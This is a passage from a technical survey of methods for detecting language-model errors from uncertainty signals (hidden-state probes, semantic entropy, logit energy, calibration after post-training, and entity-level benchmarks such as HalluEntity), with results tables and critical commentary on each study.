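Chang and colleagues mainly used the score to control sampling, limiting the model to fewer candidates when the score was high. This made the text more factual at the same level of diversity. Leaving out the floor made the results worse, which is some evidence that subtracting inherent entropy helps. The forecaster also improved text from two other model families, OPT and OpenLLaMA, although it was trained only on Pythia.

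It adds little as an error detector. Chang and colleagues tested it on three collections of true and false text, none of it written by Pythia. Adding the new score to a classifier that used only perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, raised the average of their accuracy and precision-recall results from 0.444 to 0.454. A classifier with six features from the largest and smallest models rose from 0.511 to 0.527 when it could also use the forecaster's output. In the second comparison, they chose the best features by their results on the test data, which gave the larger pool of features an advantage.

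Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for the same distinction in a small model's hidden states. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from those states whether a larger model would be confident. They ran both models on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger one could not have memorised them, and kept tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model had almost no entropy, and as inherent if the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits.

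They also made sure that each preceding token appeared equally often in both groups. Otherwise a probe could have scored well just by detecting full stops, after which almost any model is uncertain. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes trained on Wikipedia and tested on several kinds of text.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
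|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia with either set of LLaMA labels, partly because all the tokens were selected from the same narrow band of entropy.

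The probes' results look better than they should because the test left out tokens where the larger model was only somewhat uncertain. With those tokens included, the accuracy of the 7B probe with 65B labels fell from 85% to about 75%. In ordinary text, where the two groups aren't balanced, the probes were usually right when they flagged a token but missed many they should have flagged.

This is fairly direct evidence that a probe can learn to discount uncertainty about wording. A choice between synonyms should leave the larger model uncertain too, and the probes distinguished cases where it was uncertain from other cases with similar entropy. However, the evidence depends on the labels, which assume that the larger model has the relevant knowledge.

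### Does the larger model know?

If both models are uncertain about the date of an obscure battle, the token counts as inherently uncertain, so the probe learns to ignore gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and call the inherently uncertain group a "catch-all" for anything on which the larger model was also unsure.

The labels can also mistake a difference in wording for a gap in knowledge. A larger model may confidently predict an obscure idiom or an old verb form where the smaller model spreads its probability over several wordings. Using a chat model as the larger model could make this worse. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, for example, had hardly any entropy at its opening word, unlike the base version, so labels from the tuned version would count the base version's free choice of opening word as a lack of knowledge.

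The labels are also assigned without checking the facts, so a confident larger model produces the same label whether it is right or wrong.

Using a 65B model for the labels instead of a 30B one barely changed the results. Perhaps the 30B model already had enough knowledge, or perhaps the larger model's greater sensitivity to style offset its extra knowledge. Prompts with known labels would help settle this. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to write some, pairing prompts that have one answer ("Stockholm is located in") with prompts that have many ("Sweden is home to"), but they couldn't produce a varied enough set.

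They also tried a method that needs no larger model and instead measures how readily the small model copies a suggested answer. They put a copy of the prompt, completed with one of the model's own candidate tokens, before the original prompt. A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy the suggestion, while a model choosing among several acceptable tokens should remain uncertain. They repeated this for each candidate and used the lowest resulting entropy as the score. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for ordinary entropy. For three small Pythia models, it was barely above chance.

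The probes performed poorly in a later retest. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) adapted the procedure to predict how far a model's next-token distribution was from a reference distribution. The table shows $R^2$ for the largest models in four families. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

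| Model family | Disagreement between several models | Token entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

I would not read this as a refutation.

The probes had only 1,152 training contexts, whereas Ahdritz and colleagues trained theirs on more than 65,000 articles. Hidden states usually have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in such a small sample. Predicting an exact distance is also harder than sorting tokens into two well-separated groups. But the result still suggests that these probes need a lot of training data.

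### Labels from semantic entropy

Semantic entropy can also provide the labels, an approach *Semantic Entropy Probes* introduced in 2024. The researchers had a model answer each question once and stored a hidden state from that answer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict from the stored state whether the entropy was high or low. Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state, with no further sampling, and adds almost no computation. Neither training nor use requires anyone to supply the correct answers.

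The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they used the last token of the question, before the model had generated any text.

Some of this success may come from probes just recognising yes-no questions. Answers to such questions can have few meanings, so their semantic entropy tends to be low. For Llama-2-7B, AUROC was very high on BioASQ, the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions.

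Another experiment suggests that the probes learned more than that. The researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data had no such passages. The type of question stayed the same, so it can't explain the drop. An irrelevant passage would have been a useful control, since the probe might respond to any added text.

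Semantic entropy probes detected errors on familiar datasets about as well as accuracy probes, which learn from whether each answer was correct. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. This may be because semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Computing semantic entropy from ten samples still worked better than either probe.

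Wording can still affect the labels when the equivalence test makes mistakes. If the test wrongly classifies long and short versions of an answer as different in meaning, the probe may learn to treat variation in length as doubt. The experiments didn't check whether the probe's score stays the same when only the wording changes, so that remains an assumption. The probe also learns to score confident errors as safe because they have low semantic entropy, whereas an accuracy probe is trained on labels that mark them as wrong.

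Newer work still trains probes but uses different labels. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains probes on a score derived from the model's assessment of its own answers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters a copy of the model to make it uncertain about easy questions. It then trains a probe on the copy's right and wrong answers and applies the probe to the original model on hard questions.

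### Labels from checked facts

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether specific details were true. They asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable details as hallucinated.

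The probe gives every token a risk between 0 and 1 as the model writes it:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the token's hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Part of the training therefore favors a high score for at least one token in a false entity and low scores for all the tokens in a true one. A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters can change what the model writes, although a penalty during training kept the changes small.

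The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' training data included none of the medical questions in HealthBench or the problems in MATH.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
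| MATH | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' lead was smaller on short answers from the 8B version of Llama, and on TriviaQA token entropy scored slightly higher than the linear probe (0.938 versus 0.918). All the TriviaQA figures are probably higher than they would be in use, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

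The long-form results show that the probes are better at telling false names and dates from true ones, but not whether this is because they ignore wording. Training does push them to ignore it, since every token outside an entity has the label 0, including sentence openings, punctuation and connectives. But the tests scored only the entities, so a monitor could have given "The" a high score at the start of every sentence without lowering its result. The tests therefore don't show how the probes behave in the rest of the text.

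A model could often choose which true fact to mention next, even at the entities, because the prompts asked for as many specific details as possible. This freedom raises token entropy. It also affects the version of semantic entropy used here, because Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations from the point just before each entity, and these could name ten different people who all belonged in the answer. Ignoring such choices may explain part of the probes' lead.

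The MATH results are better evidence about wording. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its riskiest token, so one harmless choice could make a correct solution look wrong. The linear probe outscored token entropy by 0.175 for the 70B model and 0.063 for the 8B model. This is consistent with the probe ignoring many harmless choices, but a probe that was just better at recognising errors would also have done well.

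The same labels can also make the probe miss errors like the verb in "Churchill lost the 1951 election". If the annotator marks only the name and the date, the probe learns to treat "lost" as safe. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the median marked passage was only five tokens long.

The labels are also noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia text, the labeling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

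Probes generally transferred well. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones when both were tested on short answers. The gap was about 0.10 when probes trained on short answers were tested on long ones, so training on trivia questions isn't enough for a monitor of long text. Probes could also judge text by other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. There the probe reads the hidden states of a model that didn't write the text, so it can't be detecting the writing model's uncertainty. It seems to respond to the reading model's estimate of whether a detail is correct, which could in principle expose some confident errors.

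The best probe caught only 72% of the false entities in LongFact while flagging 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing false answers by a useful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

### Learning from the entropy values alone

Companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal its hidden states, but some give the probabilities of the top few tokens. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, built a detector that needs nothing else. Their starting point, the entropy production rate, is simply the mean token entropy computed from the 15 most likely tokens. The learned version gives each rank its own weight. If $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token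 at position $j$, that token contributes $s_{k,j} = -p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$ to the entropy, and an answer of $n$ tokens scores

$$\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{15}\beta_k\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{k,j}\Big) + \sum_{k=1}^{15}\gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j}$$

The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from answers already marked right or wrong. They let the detector treat positions with similar entropy differently. For example, an even split between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy, half from each token. A distribution with 0.86 on one token and 0.02 on each of seven others has 0.98 bits, but four fifths of it comes from the seven unlikely tokens.

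Moslonka and colleagues trained the weights on TriviaQA and tested them on WebQuestions and on 50 questions about a company's annual report. For the report questions, the detector had to tell whether the model had answered with or without the relevant pages. The table shows mean AUROC over four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

| Test | Mean entropy | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.843 |
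| WebQuestions | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Company report | 0.820 | 0.869 |

The gain shrank on new subjects but didn't vanish. But the company report is a weak test of error detection, because a missing page is not the same as a wrong answer.

This detector can't directly tell wording from doubt because it receives only sorted probabilities, not the tokens. An even split between "Neil" and "Armstrong" therefore gets the same score as one between "Neil" and "Buzz". At best, the detector can learn that some probability patterns accompany errors more often than others. Moslonka and colleagues report that the method may still raise false alarms over style and sentence structure, especially at the beginning of an answer.

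Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that averaging entropy discards useful information about its distribution. They collected 500 answers for each of 80 model-dataset pairs and compared the token entropies of correct and hallucinated answers. The distributions differed significantly in 72 pairs. After they removed the difference in means, the distributions differed in all 80.

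Removing the difference in means made more of the comparisons significant, perhaps because most tokens have almost no entropy. Suppose 60% of the tokens in both groups have zero entropy, and the means are 0.30 for correct answers and 0.35 for hallucinated ones. Subtracting each group's mean moves one cluster of zeros to −0.30 and the other to −0.35, so the two distributions now differ greatly where they used to match. If Villani and colleagues centred the data in this way, the centring produced some of the difference in shape. The original differences were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions had a median of 0.10.

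Their detector combines the mean and maximum entropy of an answer:

$$\sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

$F_0(h)$ is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers whose entropy is at most $h$. If an answer's mean token entropy is above that of 70% of the reference tokens and its maximum is above that of 98%, its score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98} = 0.83$. Averaged over the eight datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.665 for Llama-3-8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for length-normalised entropy. These small gains may not hold up, because Villani and colleagues built the reference from the same answers they tested and compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies. Each pairing of dataset and model had its own reference, so the figures don't measure how well a reference transfers to a new subject or model.

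The formula doesn't discount entropy that comes from wording. $F_0$ never decreases as entropy increases, and the correct answer about Canberra had a higher mean and maximum entropy than the wrong answer about Almaty, so no choice of reference could make the wrong answer score higher. Correctness labels didn't help either, since a reference built from all the answers worked at least as well as one built only from the correct ones.

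## Is the uncertainty that remains really ignorance?

Even a monitor that measured only the entropy of meaning, and none of the entropy of wording, would give a high uncertainty score to a model that samples at random from several right answers. It would also give a low score to a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time.

### Several right answers and unclear questions

If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, a model might answer "camel", "scorpion", "fennec fox" or "rattlesnake", all of which are correct. If the four are equally likely, the entropy of meaning is 2 bits. The earlier model that guessed evenly among four cities for the capital of France had the same score, but it was usually wrong. Requests for opinions or recommendations can also produce high entropy without error, since people can reasonably give different answers.

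*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much this harms error detection, using 539 questions in three versions each. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so the model should ask what the user means, and any direct answer counts as an error. The table shows how well three scores identified bad responses, averaged over five models, where 0 is no better than rejecting responses at random and 1 is ideal.

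| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods in the study did worse when there were several right answers or when some questions were unclear. Semantic entropy was hardly better than token entropy in any setting. Grouping answers by meaning can't solve the problem of several right answers, because right answers such as "camel" and "scorpion" have different meanings.

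Uncertainty scores rose when a question had several right answers and fell when it was missing details. When details were missing, the model probably settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so low semantic entropy does not show that a question was clear.

### Clarifying the question

One way to detect ambiguity is to clarify the question and measure how much uncertainty remains. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, build on a method of this kind that Hou and colleagues introduced in 2024. A second model writes several clarified versions $C$ of the question $x$, and the model under test answers each one several times. The entropy of meaning then splits into two parts:

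$$H(M \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(M \mid x, C)\big] + I(M; C \mid x)$$

The expected entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the answer depends on the reading of the question. For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. If both readings are equally likely and a model always answers "the New York Yankees" for teams and "Yogi Berra" for players, the total entropy is 1 bit, and all of it comes from ambiguity. If the model instead splits evenly between two teams under one reading and two players under the other, the total is 2 bits, and 1 bit remains after clarification.

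However, the uncertainty that remains after clarification isn't always ignorance. The question about desert animals is already clear, so clarifying it would leave its 2 bits of entropy in place, and the method would count them as ignorance.

Small samples can also make ignorance look like ambiguity. Suppose a model guesses so widely that no two answers match. If it gives ten answers to each of two clarified versions of a question, the entropy is 3.32 bits for each version and 4.32 bits for the pooled answers. The method would attribute the difference of 1 bit to ambiguity even if both versions meant the same thing.

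Walha and colleagues' own method, Spectral Uncertainty, replaces the groups of answers with graded similarities between the answers' embeddings, then computes entropy from eigenvalues, as kernel language entropy does. The split still works because this entropy is concave, so the entropy of the pooled answers is never lower than the average entropy of the separate versions. The table gives AUROC first for Phi-4 14B and then for Llama 4 Maverick. AmbigQA contains real questions that people labelled as ambiguous or clear, and AmbigInst contains synthetic instructions.

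| Task | Semantic entropy | Clarification with groups | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ambiguity, AmbigQA | 0.53, 0.46 | 0.63, 0.60 | 0.69, 0.60 |
| Finding ambiguity, AmbigInst | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| Finding errors, TriviaQA | 0.85, 0.72 | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.85 |
| Finding errors, Natural Questions | 0.76, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.75 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance at finding ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Clarification helped only moderately on these real questions. The test used 200 of them, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04.

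The error-detection results are based on total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity, so they don't show that separating out the ambiguity helps a monitor. Spectral Uncertainty also used up to 100 answers per question (ten for each of up to ten clarifications), compared with ten for semantic entropy, and the extra answers may explain some of its lead.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Error predictors trained on uncertainty scores did better when they also received a signal for how ambiguous the question was. This held across the models, datasets and scores tested. Estimates from an ambiguity classifier often worked as well as human labels or better, perhaps because the estimates were graded and the labels were only yes or no.

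### Repeating the question

Yadkori and colleagues' iterative prompting (2024) is better suited to clear questions with several right answers. It adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt and asks the question again. If several answers are right, adding one shouldn't change the probabilities of the others, but it may if the model is guessing.

The score is the mutual information between successive answers. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. If it is still evenly split after giving either one, the mutual information is zero. If it repeats its first answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Ahdritz and colleagues use the same idea to test how readily a model copies a suggested answer.

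The method could go wrong if "camel" in the prompt leads the model to name a different animal, because the answers would then depend on each other even though the model has learned them all. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also scores zero.

### The dispute over the labels

Walha and colleagues call uncertainty due to ambiguity aleatoric and the remaining uncertainty epistemic. *Semantic Energy* instead describes everything that semantic entropy measures as aleatoric. If a model is guessing between Canberra and Sydney, the same 1 bit of uncertainty is therefore epistemic in the first paper and aleatoric in the second.

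*Position* (2025) argues that the traditional terms are unsuitable for agents built on language models, partly because definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. In its example, only two possible models remain after learning, and each assigns all its probability to a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain. Another definition bases it on how far the question is from well-established data.

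*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "too crude" for language models, though possibly still an important conceptual foundation. For example, more training can't reveal what a particular user meant by an unclear question, which suggests that the uncertainty is aleatoric. But a clarifying question can remove it, as *Why Don't You Know?* points out. Liang and colleagues note more generally that the boundary between the categories depends on the inputs, outputs and models under consideration.

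*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) keeps the traditional split, in which epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between possible versions of the model. No practical method can estimate the entropy-based measure of this disagreement for models as large as language models, so the paper uses a variance-based approximation.

For an error monitor, the critics have the better case, because neither label determines what the system should do. *Why Don't You Know?* instead distinguishes sources of uncertainty that call for different responses. If the model lacks knowledge, the system should search or decline to answer. If the question is unclear, it should ask the user, and if any of several answers would be acceptable, it should answer.

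### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* sampled ten responses per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations. Confident errors were probably more common, since this figure leaves out wrong answers that the model repeated in different words.

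*Semantic Energy* tries to detect such errors from logits, the numbers a model computes for every token before it turns them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the top two logits are 30 and 20 for one question and 12 and 2 for another, and all the others are far lower. The top token has a probability of 0.99995 in both cases. *Semantic Energy* treats lower logits as a sign that the model has had less training relevant to a question, so it gives the second question a higher risk score.

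If $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of the token that the model wrote at position $t$ of answer $i$, a group $C$ of answers with the same meaning scores

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled answers and $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$. The table shows how often the model was wrong when all its samples had the same meaning, and how well the new score detected errors.

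| Model and questions | Wrong when all samples agreed | Energy AUROC when all agreed | Semantic entropy AUROC, all questions | Energy AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 0.751 | 0.810 |

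When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. The logits contain a little information that the agreement hides.

It isn't obvious that the overall level of the logits should contain any information about ignorance, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't favour any particular level. The researchers acknowledge that logits are not strictly a measure of energy, and attribute the useful pattern to how training initialises and regularises the network. The formula also gives every token equal weight, so wording could affect the score if some kinds of token tend to have higher logits than others.

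*Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines output uncertainty with a measure of how stable the answer is across several runs with random variation. The combination outperformed strong uncertainty-only scores on three sets of questions, especially on hallucinations that the researchers had deliberately provoked.

### What post-training does to the signal

Confident errors would be rare if the model's probabilities matched how often it was right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether probabilities and accuracy match for whole answers. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

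The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning, regardless of their size or whether they answered in single words or full sentences. Their distribution over meanings is therefore a good guide to the chance of an error.

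Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% right. Shifting some probability away from every wording of its most likely answer would make it better at predicting text, so training should already have made that change. The change is possible only if the model can estimate how likely each meaning is before it writes the first word. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such change would improve its predictions, but their claim that training reaches that point is partly conjecture.

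Later training often makes the calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was much worse. Most miscalibrated chat models were overconfident. When a model is overconfident, unanimous samples don't mean the answer is almost certainly right, which fits the high error rates in the *Semantic Energy* results.

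Poor calibration doesn't necessarily lower AUROC. If confidence rises from 60% to 90% on hard questions and from 80% to 97% on easier ones, the questions stay in the same order. But if it rises to nearly 100% on both, ten samples will usually agree on either kind of question, and the monitor can no longer rank them.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also made the models miscalibrated, sometimes in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though well below 100% of attempts produced it. A monitor would overestimate the risk if it treated the share of attempts that gave other answers as the chance that the most common answer was wrong.

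Fine-tuning can also bring some variation back. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* trained models on several wordings of each correct answer and, in another version, used DPO to favour varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The training examples varied only in wording, but the models' answers also came to vary more in meaning, mainly when the models were hallucinating. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to between 0.807 and 0.816, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. But on NQ-Open, ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 0.676 to 0.745, close to the best result of 0.752.

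### Refusals and invented references

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four chat models on 100 questions with known answers and 100 that the models couldn't answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, at 0.28 to 0.36, because it was highest when they made things up.

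A refusal such as "I don't know" had low entropy, just like a confident correct answer. This is a problem for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but less of a problem for detecting errors, because declining an unanswerable question is the right response. Giving a refusal a low risk score is a mistake only if the model should have been able to answer.

On questions that asked for references, the signal reversed, and invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily produce text in the form "Smith et al., 2024", whereas a real reference requires particular details that the model may be less sure of. A monitor based on entropy would therefore flag real references more often than invented ones. Looking references up in a database avoids this. When the system could check 30% of its outputs, choosing them by entropy raised accuracy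 from 75.8% to 90.2%, and adding the lookup raised it to 91.8%.

### Samples that disagree despite near-certain tokens

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, small models had a mean token entropy below 0.01 bits, whether their answers were right or wrong. Yet sampled answers to the same question often disagreed. On one multiple-choice question, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a recorded entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The correct answer was B.

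These measurements can't describe the same distribution. Mudgal reports that every token had a probability above 0.999. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of drawing another letter in exactly three of five samples would be about one in 100 million. The sampling settings also kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 95% of the probability, so D would have been the only token left to draw.

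Splitting an answer's entropy into meaning and wording leads to the same conclusion, since the total can't be lower than the entropy of the meaning. Mudgal doesn't explain the discrepancy. The samples may have come from a different prompt, or the program may have recorded the probabilities at the wrong stage or position, so the study gives little reason to think that token entropy fails in small models in general.

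The system's gains in accuracy don't measure how well semantic entropy detects errors. When the sampled answers differed enough in meaning, the system passed the question to a larger model, which raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The larger model would have improved many answers even if the system had chosen the questions at random. Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions.

Gemma3-1B had almost no semantic entropy on any dataset, although it got 35% to 60% of the questions wrong. Sampling also failed to expose these errors, because the model repeated them across samples.

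### What each stage of the computation can reveal

Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to where a monitor observes the model. Each part of the network adds an update to a vector called the hidden state. Some information is lost when the model turns the final hidden state into token probabilities, and more is lost when an equivalence test turns the probabilities of complete answers into a distribution over meanings.

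| Observation point | What a monitor can observe there | What the next step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Component updates | What each part of the network adds | Which part added what |
| Hidden state | The sum of the updates | The vector's length and the overall level of the logits |
| Token probabilities | How likely each token or complete answer is | Wording |
| Meanings | How likely each distinct answer is | |

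Once a processing step makes two cases identical, a monitor can't tell them apart at any later step. *Semantic Energy* can separate cases with identical probabilities because it uses the logits before the model converts them to probabilities. Removing differences in wording is useful because wording provides little information about correctness, but the resulting distribution over meanings can't show why all the samples agree.

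An earlier point contains more information, but that information may be harder to use. For example, a monitor can calculate the distribution over meanings from token probabilities only if it has those probabilities for complete answers.

Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, and tested how much each stage improved the prediction. They began with features of meaning from 20 samples, then added features from the earlier stages one at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.871 with meanings alone, and rose to 0.884 after adding token probabilities, 0.908 after adding hidden states and 0.910 after adding component updates. For the other two models, all the added features together raised AUROC by less than 0.02. The gains were also small on multiple-choice questions, where an answer is a single letter and has no wording to remove.

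Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which supports using probes to find such errors. But all the classifiers scored lower as the model's confidence rose, partly because the measure Liang and colleagues used tends to fall as errors become rarer.

Even a monitor with complete access to the model's computation may be unable to detect some errors. If every training text gave the same wrong birth year for a minor poet, the model could process that year exactly as it processes a true one, and the monitor would need a source outside the model to find the error.

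## How much do these corrections improve error detection?

Most results so far come from researchers who chose the tests for their own methods. Existing methods look less effective in benchmarks that compare them on the same material. Grouping answers by meaning often does no better than plain token probabilities, and weighting tokens helps in some tests but not in others. Trained probes usually perform best if they have labelled examples to learn from. All of these comparisons depend on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong, and hardly any include a count of false alarms at harmless tokens.

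### Word by word through a biography

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduced HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 "entities". An entity here can be any word or short phrase, and about 15% of them are false. Neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as correct, so the dataset can reveal false alarms that a test on names alone would miss.

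The scores came from 17 open models that read the finished text, not from ChatGPT itself. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. The last three columns use the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the same data, and the final column is calculated from the two before it.

| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | False entities caught | Flags that were right | Correct entities flagged |
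|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 74% | 18% | 60% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 86% | 17% | 74% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| SAR (weights from deletion) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 51% | 26% | 26% |
| Keyword method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.40 | 66% | 38% | 19% |

Claim-conditioned probability flagged everything at its best threshold, but its larger area under the precision-recall curve means it put more errors near the top of the ranking than entropy did. It had clearly beaten entropy in earlier tests on biographies, but those tests scored whole claims and skipped function words, which the formula here includes.

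Hallucinations were more common later in a sentence, making up 9% of the first six words, 25% of the middle words and 36% of the last six. Surprisal produced the most false alarms at the start of a sentence and missed the most errors at the end. In one biography, surprisal was higher for "Fernandinho began" than for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The model's freedom to choose how to open a sentence would produce this pattern.

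The mismatch is bad enough that a monitor could detect errors better from word position alone than from entropy. In a 20-word sentence with these error rates, a score based only on whether a word was among the first six, the middle eight or the last six would have an AUROC of about 0.66, which is well above entropy's and about the same as SAR's.

The keyword method benefits from ignoring everything except nouns and names, because 34% of nouns and 31% of proper nouns were hallucinated, compared with only 12% of prepositions. Part of its lead therefore comes from focusing on the kinds of word that tend to be false. It was much worse at telling true names from false ones, and marked "American" and "A Bronx Tale" as risky where both were accurate. Carrying doubt forward from earlier words helped it catch more errors late in the sentence but also caused more false alarms there. For most types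 of name, SAR raised few false alarms but missed many errors.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on whole responses, using four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses, and methods that need samples used five per question. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT-NLI checks whether the samples contradict the answer shown to the user, and SAPLMA is a probe trained on hidden states.

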